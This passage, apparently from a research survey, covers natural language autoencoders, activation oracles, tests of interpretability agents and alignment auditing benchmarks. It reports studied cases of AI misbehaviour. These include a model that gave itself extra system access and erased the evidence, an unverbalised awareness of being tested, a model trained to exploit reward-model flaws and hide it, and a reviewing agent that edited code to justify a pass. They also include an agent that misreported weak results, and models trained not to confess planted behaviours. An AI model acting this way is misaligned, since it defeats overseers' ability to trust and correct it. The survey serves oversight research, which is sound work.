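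Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because the target model was never given activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a model might be thinking at the end of each. They first trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on these descriptions, which typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbaliser close to its initial style.

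### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false explanation

The training objective compares only activations, so the verbaliser gets the same reward for a true explanation and a false one if both lead to the same reconstruction. The reconstructor also trains on the verbaliser's writing, so it can learn what the verbaliser's mistakes usually mean. For example, if the verbaliser names the wrong king whenever a text is about Korean royal history, the reconstructor can learn to treat that name as a sign of the topic and reconstruct the activations well.

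*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it. A sentence may contain enough information to pick out the right activation but be wrong about what the activation does.

Training can also fail to reward true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two activations, in which the target is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). If the target is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities. But the two that remain average to zero, so the reconstructor cannot expect to do any better than it would without the explanation, and the verbaliser gains nothing by giving it.

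*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests how well an NLA can reconstruct activations when its descriptions are false. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first started from Claude's ordinary descriptions, and the second from descriptions in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, their reconstructions were almost equally good, with an FVE of 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second, even though another Claude model judged only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims to be plausible.

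Claude's false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word alone may account for much of the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67.

The post also shows that training removes some kinds of false material. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every input, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. An error that varies with the text is more likely to survive and would be harder for an overseer to notice.

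### What the explanations contributed to audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model seemed to treat the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English without translating the replies, and later found such data.

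In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how features affect an output, supported this and showed that the model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone.

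An overseer who saw only the reply could not have distinguished these possibilities. In both cases, however, the NLA supplied a hypothesis and other evidence confirmed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the explanations this way.

They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the explanation for any of them mentioned an evaluation. This happened in 4% of the ordinary coding sessions used as a control, and in both of those sessions people were discussing evaluation design. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark showed signs of awareness, compared with less than 1%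 of ordinary Claude conversations.

Because nobody can directly check whether the model believed it was in a test, the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. More realistic prompts tended to lower the measured awareness, and adding a testing-related direction to the activations raised it. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages depend on the method. With 50 explanations per transcript, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 explanations would alone flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model mentioned the evaluation in its output more often than the NLA detected awareness.

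Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report further uses in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. In one case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself greater access to a computer system and then removed the evidence, and the NLA's explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. An overseer may need this kind of information to tell a cover-up from a harmless tidy-up.

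To measure how much NLAs help an investigation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to an auditing agent. The agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on text about 52 supposed biases in reward models, all from a fictional Oxford study. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models.

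Agents with an NLA could do this without searching the training data, while agents that used sparse autoencoders in earlier work had depended on that data. Sparse autoencoders also gave no reliable improvement. However, the NLA did not help the agents find significantly more biases. It also had to use the right layer, because explanations from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the model's knowledge of reward models. An overseer who did not know which layer to choose could have missed the main finding.

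The volume of explanation also limits these methods. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. No overseer could read that much, so another AI system would have to summarise it.

### How much of an explanation is true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that individual claims in an explanation are often false. They checked claims about the text that the target model was reading, since people can verify these. For Opus 4.6, according to the Alignment Forum post on their results, 64% of claims about the general theme were right, compared with 28% about particular names and 24% about details. Claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

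Lek and colleagues found more errors in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They used a language model to check each claim and found that between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly said the text was about someone's real name, but gave three wrong names.

Even so, a reader who saw only an explanation chose the correct continuation of the text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. An overseer can therefore learn a lot from an explanation whose details are mostly wrong, if they know which parts to trust.

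An explanation can fail the test of support and still be true of the model. For example, the preceding text may not support a correct claim about what the target model is about to write. The test also does not assess the claims that matter most in an audit, such as whether the model intended to mislead a user.

It is also unclear whether more training makes the errors worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the error rate stayed about the same in Claude models, but Lek and colleagues found that in three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. In the normal NLA from the Alignment Forum post, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. The studies used different models and judges, but none found that better reconstruction made the explanations more accurate overall.

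Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 claims from a released NLA, one at a time, to test how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed many facts that the activations were known to contain. Paraphrasing an explanation did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The score therefore seems to depend on the general subject, and the verbaliser can fill in the details almost freely.

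Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five runs with ordinary training, the NLAs developed private codes, false phrases that carried real information to the reconstructor. When he replaced the reconstructor with one that had not trained alongside the verbaliser, these phrases lost most of their value, while true claims kept theirs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of such codes in the much larger NLAs that auditors use, since paraphrasing or translating the explanations barely affected reconstruction.

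For informed oversight, an explanation also needs to contain knowledge that the target model would not give in an ordinary answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with Qwen3-8B, another small open model. They asked it for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This is direct evidence that an interpreter can recover knowledge a model has but does not report. Mossing also worked on the original NLA research, so the result is not fully independent.

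Knowing what a model represents may not tell the overseer what the model would do in other circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Access to an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) did not improve its predictions. Over 1,294 cases, the tools changed its score by −0.012 to +0.004, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what would happen under different conditions. If they are right, the overseer has to change the prompt and run the model again to find out.

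### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles let users specify what to look for, which NLAs do not. The oracle receives activations and a question, such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?", and answers in words. It learns from examples with known answers. For instance, researchers might take activations from a conversation in which the user asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, and train the oracle to say what the assistant will discuss.

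This makes it easier to investigate a specific suspicion, but the question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that small changes in wording shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle explained a response about bypassing electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names. If an overseer asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can guess "yes" from the question alone. If an NLA mentions Russian without any prompting, that is less likely to be a coincidence.

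The two methods also train on different evidence. Oracles need questions with known answers, which people can supply only when they already know what the activations should contain. An NLA needs no such answers, but its training objective does not check its claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to combine the methods by turning verbalisers into oracles. The resulting oracles did better than those with no earlier training in reading activations. A simpler form of earlier training that used less compute, in which the model learned to reproduce the text that came before an activation, often worked about as well.

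Huang and colleagues instead force the information through a small set of learned concepts before the interpreter answers. A user can inspect these concepts, which are more definite than the oracle's answer alone.

### What these systems share with the training schemes

In iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help a human reach a verdict, which is then used to train a model. Current interpreters provide some of this help, but they are not part of a full loop in which the verdict trains a model.

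| System | Decomposition | Assistant trained on human feedback about interpretation | Human verdict | Verdict trains the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues' method | People assign one neuron at a time | No | Not needed for each explanation | No |
| InterpAgent | Separate agents find and explain features | No | The user can review the log | No |
| Natural language autoencoder | None within an activation | No, it trains on reconstruction | Researchers judge the findings | No |
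| Activation oracle | The user chooses the questions | No, it trains on known answers | The user judges the answers | No |

The decomposition is mostly incomplete. Bills and colleagues produced explanations of single neurons, but had no procedure for combining them into an answer about the whole model. The auditing agent with an NLA came closer. It provoked a behaviour, read explanations of several activations and drew a conclusion about the cause. But a language model graded that conclusion, and two of the researchers had first checked the model's grading on 22 reports.

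None of these systems includes an assistant trained on human feedback about interpretation. Such feedback would tend to reward convincing descriptions whether or not they were true. Bazzani and Mossing tried a limited alternative at the end of NLA training, using a language model as a judge to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. The explanations became substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training instead, the explanations became vague and hesitant, because vague claims are less likely to be wrong. The judge also could not check claims about the target model's reasoning, and a human judge would have had the same problem.

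Oxford AIGI's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) suggests a standard for useful human verdicts. In its example, a family doctor uses a model's prediction, and the explanation should enable the doctor to notice when something is wrong. Current NLAs meet this standard only in part. If an explanation mentions a symptom the patient does not have, the doctor cannot tell whether the model was wrong about the patient or the verbaliser was wrong about the model.

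Interpreters can already affect later training, but only through people. For example, when an NLA leads researchers to faulty training data, the researchers can remove it before they train another model. This is very different from the continuous reward in recursive reward modelling, but it has the advantage that researchers can confirm the data is faulty before removing it.

Dingeto changes the target model differently, training it to keep chosen facts easy for a simple probe to read so that an overseer can compare an NLA's claims with the probe's output. On a model with 160 million weights, a probe could then distinguish true claims from false ones almost perfectly, even after an adversary had rewritten the false claims to improve their reconstruction score. However, someone has to choose the facts in advance, and the training doesn't use any verdict about the model's behaviour.

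### Whether a weaker model can interpret a stronger one

Recursive reward modelling needs a weaker assistant to help judge a stronger agent, but most interpretability research tests the easier case, in which a stronger model explains a weaker one. GPT-4 explained the far weaker GPT-2 XL, large commercial models explained small Gemma models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated Claude Haiku 3.5. Even with a small target, GPT-4o mini gained less from InterpAgent's loop than the stronger models did. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando expect better models to be better interpreters, but this helps an overseer only if the target models improve more slowly than the interpreters.

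NLAs partly avoid the problem because the verbaliser is a copy of its target. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that a model has privileged access to its own computations and can learn to describe them. A weaker model can then work with the description. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims about a text in Opus 4.6's explanations, and found Haiku generally reliable. But Haiku only had to read the text and the explanation, and it depended on a copy of Opus to interpret the activations.

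In the experiment on knowledge that Qwen3-8B does not report, Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the same facts much more accurately than Qwen from the text alone. A stronger assistant may therefore have less need to look inside the target. A weaker assistant should benefit more from an interpreter, but Qwen was reading about its own activations, and the experiment did not test a weaker reader.

Current practice includes a modest version of an earlier model interpreting a later one. Anthropic's NLAs often start from an early stage of a Claude model's training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they seem to work on other versions of the same model, though the researchers did not study this carefully. Using NLAs this way resembles Hubinger's proposal to use a previous version of M to inspect the current one, but versions of one model may differ much less than successive agents in recursive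 reward modelling.

Making the interpreter from the target also has a drawback, because the copy may be unable to express whatever the original cannot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words, and an NLA made from it could fail too, while a method that examines the activations directly might still find the trigger. An overseer could then learn more from a simple probe than from an interpreter as capable as the target.

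## How to test an agent's explanation

Overseers need a way to check whether an explanation is true, whichever kind of interpreter produced it. Researchers have developed several tests, but they measure different things, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

### Four questions about one explanation

Consider the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, an early language model, correctly continues it with "Mary". One component that contributes to this answer is an attention head called 9.9. At each token, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight and brings in information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. Suppose an agent reports that head 9.9 finds the recipient's name and copies it to the end of the sentence. The overseer could ask four questions about this report:

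- Does it sound right? Anyone can answer this without examining the model, but false explanations can sound right too.
- Does it match an expert's explanation? This one does, because the researchers who first analysed the circuit called 9.9 a "name mover head".
- Does it predict behaviour? Someone who knows only the explanation should be able to work out what the head will do with a new sentence. Bills and colleagues' simulation scores ask this question about neurons.
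- Does it name what causes the behaviour? If so, interfering with the head should change the model's answer in the way the explanation implies.

Different tests of the same explanation can give different answers, as they did for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons whose explanations GPT-4 had rated highest. It first treated each explanation as a prediction of which texts would activate the neuron. Only 64% of the predicted activations occurred, and the explanations predicted only half of the actual activations. The paper then intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that GPT-2 XL used them to process the concepts in their explanations. An overseer who relied on GPT-4's ratings would have accepted all of these explanations.

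### Comparing an agent with published research

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether an agent could reach the same conclusions as human experts. They chose six published circuit analyses in which researchers had described what the components do and grouped them by function. Two analyses concern sentences like the one about Mary and John, each in a different model. The others concern comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits have between 8 and 64 components.

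The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in each circuit and had to explain them one at a time. It had four tools:

- The first listed the tokens in a prompt with their positions, so that the agent could specify where to measure.
- The second displayed the weights that a head gives to earlier tokens.
- The logit lens converted a component's output directly into a prediction of the next token.
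- Activation patching let the agent test what a component causes.

The agent started with results from 10 prompts. In each round it interpreted the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, often with prompts of its own. For example, to find out whether head 9.9 responds only to giving, it tried the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It finally described the head as identifying the person who receives an action. It added that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim none of its experiments had tested. Once the agent had described every component, Claude grouped them by function without running further experiments.

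Haklay and colleagues measured agreement with the experts in three ways. For the first two, GPT-5 acted as a judge and matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the experts' descriptions:

1. Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose individual descriptions GPT-5 matched to the correct expert group.
2. Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the descriptions of the agent's groups and averages the results over those groups.
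3. Component assignment accuracy compares only the groupings, using whichever pairing of the agent's groups with the experts' groups gives the most matches. If the experts grouped five heads as ABC and DE, and the agent grouped them as AB and CDE, four of the five heads match.

The researchers ran the analysis of each circuit three times. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Its explanations were fairly close to the published ones but did not consistently match them.

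For comparison, a one-shot system had Claude write an explanation based on a fixed set of results from the same tools. It did about as well as the agent, so letting the agent design experiments brought no consistent gain on these measures.

The measures are also fairly easy to score well on. GPT-5 had to choose the closest expert description. The circuit for comparing years has only two groups, so a judge choosing at random would be right half the time for that circuit. A description could contain a false claim and still be closest to the correct one.

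### When the experts are wrong or incomplete

An agent that disagrees with an expert is not always wrong. In Pythia-160M, another small model, earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of varied text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label may describe something the head often does, but it does not fully describe the head's function.

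The researchers found a similar problem in the circuit that tracks objects in boxes. Experts had described a large group of its attention heads as retrieving the correct object. On 500 examples, the researchers checked whether each head attended most to that object, whether its output favoured a wrong object, and whether replacing its output made the correct answer more likely. Some heads did not behave as the published description implied, so an agent that described one of them accurately could get a lower score.

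### What a correct conclusion hides

Comparing final explanations also leaves out how the agent reached them. The agent tested its ideas on new sentences, which the one-shot system could not do, but the measures did not count this testing.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, compared their own agent, HyVE, which has to test its hypotheses, with Claude Code, a general coding agent that could work as it liked. Each identified the overall task of a circuit in 76.7% of 31 cases. But Claude Code ran a causal experiment in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model. An overseer who saw only the answers would not know what evidence supported each one.

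*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks the evidence in interpretability research by rerunning the code. It was tried on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. In one of the AI projects, an agent had tried to replicate the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. It reported that the results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance and so did not reproduce the behaviour at all. In another project, the reported correlation was 0.66, but the reviewing agent got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it.

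The reviewing agent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of checks when it could run code, but on only about 45% when it could not. The reviewer also needs supervision. In early trials it sometimes edited the code it was reviewing to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, and the researchers had to restrict its access to the files.

### Remembering and guessing

Bai and colleagues suspected that the agent with the failed circuit had drawn its conclusion from published work it remembered. Haklay and colleagues tested for such memories directly by asking Claude what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit. Claude listed the heads and their functions without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

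Someone reading the agent's reports could easily have missed this. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own wording, and made mistakes in its explanations even though it could recall the published ones. Removing famous names from the prompts or looking for copied phrases would therefore not be enough to rule out recall.

An agent can also guess. When asked about the circuit for objects in boxes, Claude said it did not recognise the research, but it still outlined a similar algorithm. Researchers have analysed only a few simple tasks in this way, so there are few plausible answers to choose from.

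To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results it received. They shuffled each set of results and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

mixed result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

At noise level α = 0 the agent received the true results, and at α = 1 it received only shuffled ones. Its accuracy changed little at lower noise levels but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, and the one-shot system followed the same pattern. Both systems therefore used the evidence, since their accuracy would have stayed the same if they had relied entirely on memory.

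This does not show that the agents reasoned their way to the explanation, because a system could use the evidence to identify a published head and then recall its function. Shuffling the results would make identifying the head harder as well.

### Testing whether components are interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues proposed another test that needs no expert explanations. It assumes that if two heads do the same job, the model should behave much the same after they exchange weights. The test has four steps:

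1. Take two heads in the circuit and swap the weights that determine which tokens they attend to. Measure how much the model's probabilities for the next token change.
2. Restore the model, swap the weights that determine what information the heads pass on, and measure the change again.
3. Average the two changes to get the distance between the heads. A small distance means that the heads are nearly interchangeable.
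4. Repeat this for every pair of heads and check whether heads in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups.

The last step uses a silhouette score. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. If the two distances were swapped, it would score −0.6, which suggests it belongs in the other group. The score for a whole grouping is the average over its heads.

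| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones on all five circuits, and worse than the experts' on average. The one-shot system again did about as well as the agent. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the experts' groups. In the fifth, from Pythia-160M, there was almost no relationship. Pythia-160M is also the model with the doubtful previous-token head, but the data are not enough to tell whether the experts' groups or the swap test was at fault.

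In three circuits, the agent's best run scored higher than the experts. Choosing the best of many runs favours the agent, so this is weak evidence that it found better groups. Still, the result suggests that an overseer could usefully run an agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping without consulting an expert.

The test covers only attention heads, so it cannot assess circuits that depend on other components. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent describes the heads, so an agent that correctly grouped the heads that copy names but said they detect verbs would score the same. Two heads could also do the same job but represent information differently. Swapping their weights would then disrupt the model and make them look unrelated. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that addresses only some of the problems they found.

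### Causal tests depend on the interventions

An explanation that names a cause needs a more direct test, such as activation patching. If head 9.9 copies the recipient's name, replacing its output should make the model less likely to give that name. But the score from such a test is an average over the interventions the researchers choose, so a different set can give a different score (*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, 2026).

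An agent that selects its own tests could make an explanation look stronger than it is, even by accident. Suppose that patching an attention head changes the model's answer in 90% of sentences about giving and 10% of sentences about talking. Researchers would measure an average effect of 90% if they tested only sentences about giving, but 50% if they tested equal numbers of both.

An intervention that has no effect also does not prove that the model ignores the factor being tested, as the example of gender and career advice showed. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether a cue that had influenced a model's answer also affected the model's explanation of that answer, either by editing the activations along one direction at one position or by replacing a whole component. The paper notes that if these interventions have no effect, the model could still be using the cue through another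 direction, a more complicated encoding or untested components. A model can also have backup heads that do the same job, so removing one head may change nothing.

### Models with known mechanisms

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' interpretations by building models whose mechanisms they already know. Khan and colleagues used 84 small circuits with 163 components. Each circuit started as a short program, such as one that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Software converted the program into a neural network. Further training then made the weights more like those of an ordinary model while keeping each step in a known component. In the letter-x example, one component marks each x and another calculates the fraction. The researchers left out the Mary-and-John circuit because agents might remember it.

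HyVE examines a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test refutes the proposal, it can try again, up to three times. It then assigns the component to one of five general roles and writes a description. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it chose the correct role for 79% of components, compared with 44% for an agent that always chose the most common role. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it identified the overall task of 83% of circuits. Its descriptions of individual components were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

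The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fit their observations, but they had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. Claude's code ran 93% of the time, though its experiments were weaker. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correctly identified tasks fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents therefore got many answers right without any causal test, even on circuits they were unlikely to remember.

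Success on these small circuits did not carry over reliably to an ordinary model. Khan and colleagues gave HyVE a circuit of 10 components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The answer could be read from some of these components, although interventions showed that the model hardly depended on them. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, mainly because it assumed that a component that reflects the answer must help to produce it. The test covered only one small circuit, but it shows why an overseer should not choose an assistant only by its score on artificial models.

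When researchers know a model's mechanism, they can also test whether an explanation predicts what the model will do. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might violate a policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. Some models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some were trained to cite a false rule, and some were not trained to give explanations.

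GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one other source of information, and wrote a guess at the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then used that guess to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Information given to GPT-5.1 | Models not trained to explain | Models trained to explain truthfully | Models trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
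| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model was truthful, asking it worked better than any other method. Otherwise the most useful method was relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. The other methods in the table for examining the model's internals gave no reliable benefit. This fits the earlier finding that access to several interpretability tools did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effect of a changed prompt.

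An explanation can also identify causes without making predictions accurate. For rules that used four pieces of information, relevance patching raised the score for identifying those pieces from 34.0% to 56.7%. Prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because GPT-5.1 still had to work out the exact thresholds and how the conditions fitted together. An overseer could use such an explanation to learn whether a model considers oversight at all, but could not rely on it to predict what the model will do next.

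Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that fail on such simple rules are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Success on them is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the rules and labelled every relevant piece of information in the input, while an ordinary model may have no short rule to find.

### What to reward, and what people can label

If the overseer in recursive reward modelling rewarded an assistant for agreeing with experts, the assistant would learn the experts' mistakes. An assistant that called head 2.6 a previous-token head would get more reward than one that reported the 42% figure. In iterated amplification, the assistant would learn the same label if the person it imitates took the answer from the published analysis.

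Such a reward would also favour recall, because an assistant that remembers the published answer scores as well as one that runs 14 experiments, and is less likely to be misled by a failed test. An assistant that relies on recall could score well throughout training and then have nothing to recall when the overseer asks about a new model. Adding a second AI judge might not expose the problem, since that judge may remember the same research.

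An assistant could be rewarded for identifying mechanisms that are already known, for predicting the agent's behavior correctly, or for giving explanations that pass causal tests. An assistant trained on artificial circuits, whose mechanisms are known, may learn what such circuits usually look like, and one trained on predictions may find patterns unrelated to the cause of the behavior. In causal tests, the overseer or a separate program should choose the interventions after the assistant has committed to an explanation, so that the assistant cannot pick interventions that favor its explanation.

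None of these studies trained an assistant on such a reward. Zhong and colleagues came closest by having Claude Code revise an interpretability agent for about 25 hours to raise its score on one type of decision. Predictions improved by only one or two percentage points over relevance patching. The gains carried over to other types of decision, so there was little sign that the agent had merely adapted to the test, but these revisions applied much weaker pressure than training would.

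Human labels are still useful if the overseer does not treat them as an answer key. People can check an AI judge on a sample, as Khan and colleagues did with 68 descriptions. Agreement between the human and AI ratings was 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People can also rate whether an experiment could have refuted the agent's hypothesis. They don't need to know the right explanation to do this, so it would be possible even for a model that nobody has studied.

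Human reviewers also notice different problems than agents do. In Bai and colleagues' study, 67 problems were found by both the human reviewers and the reviewing agent, 51 by the agent alone, and 20 by the humans alone. In one case, only the human reviewer noticed that a figure reported for a whole set of tasks came from translation alone. The comparison is rough, because only one person reviewed each project and the reviewers also co-wrote the study.

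The overseer can treat expert explanations as hypotheses too. When an agent disagrees with an expert, the overseer can work out what each explanation predicts and run an experiment for which the predictions differ. Haklay and colleagues did this for attention head 2.6 by counting how often it attended to the previous token, which didn't require assuming that either the expert or the agent was right.

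## Whole-model audits run by agents and reviewed by people

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI system. When an agent explains one component, such as attention head 9.9, someone has already chosen what needs explaining. An auditor starts with a whole model and no description of what is wrong, and the model may not have a problem at all. The auditor has to find any problem that exists and give a reviewer enough evidence to tell it from a false lead. An agent can be good at finding problems and still leave the reviewer unable to tell which findings are real.

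### From human teams to agents

In 2025, Anthropic tested auditing on a model with a known problem. One group of researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated it without knowing the objective. Their techniques included searching the training data, examining the model with sparse autoencoders and studying its behaviour. Three of the four teams found the objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models.

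A game like this needs skilled people, and nobody can play it again after learning the answer. An agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. Later in 2025, Anthropic introduced three auditing agents, which VentureBeat describes:

- The investigator looks for any problem in a model by chatting with it, analysing data and using interpretability tools.
- The evaluation agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher has specified, and uses them to tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
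- The red-teaming agent tries to provoke many kinds of worrying behaviour. Anthropic developed it for its assessment of Claude 4.

The evaluation agent has the easiest job because a person tells it what to look for. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that the investigator succeeded in only 13% of its attempts at the game that three of the four human teams had won. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to the investigator's successes.

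### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single planted objective cannot show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models for agents to audit. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others depend on the circumstances. For example, one model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

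The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed to the behaviour at a rate of about 51%, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations.

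A model that confesses is too easy to audit, so the researchers also trained each one not to confess. The milder method trained the model on answers with the confession removed. The stricter method also penalised confessions, and it brought the confession rate down to about 2% or less. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and suppressed confessions in two ways, which produced 56 models.

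The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. Each audit has four steps:

1. The agent chats with the target model and can set its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. In most configurations it also has one extra tool.
2. It keeps a log of its observations and a list of behaviours the model might have.
3. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows the list to ten predictions.
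4. Another language model compares the predictions with the planted behaviour. The audit succeeds if any of the ten matches.

The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools. A successful audit may include nine wrong predictions, so in practice a person would have to work out which prediction was right. The benchmark does not measure how long that would take or how often people would choose correctly.

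### What access to internals added

The three most successful tools did not use the target model's internals. Each has a second language model write many different prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results to the agent. The prompts can have the target continue raw text, write what a user would say next, or finish a reply whose opening words are supplied.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
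|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts for continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for writing a user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many prompts for finishing a given reply | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
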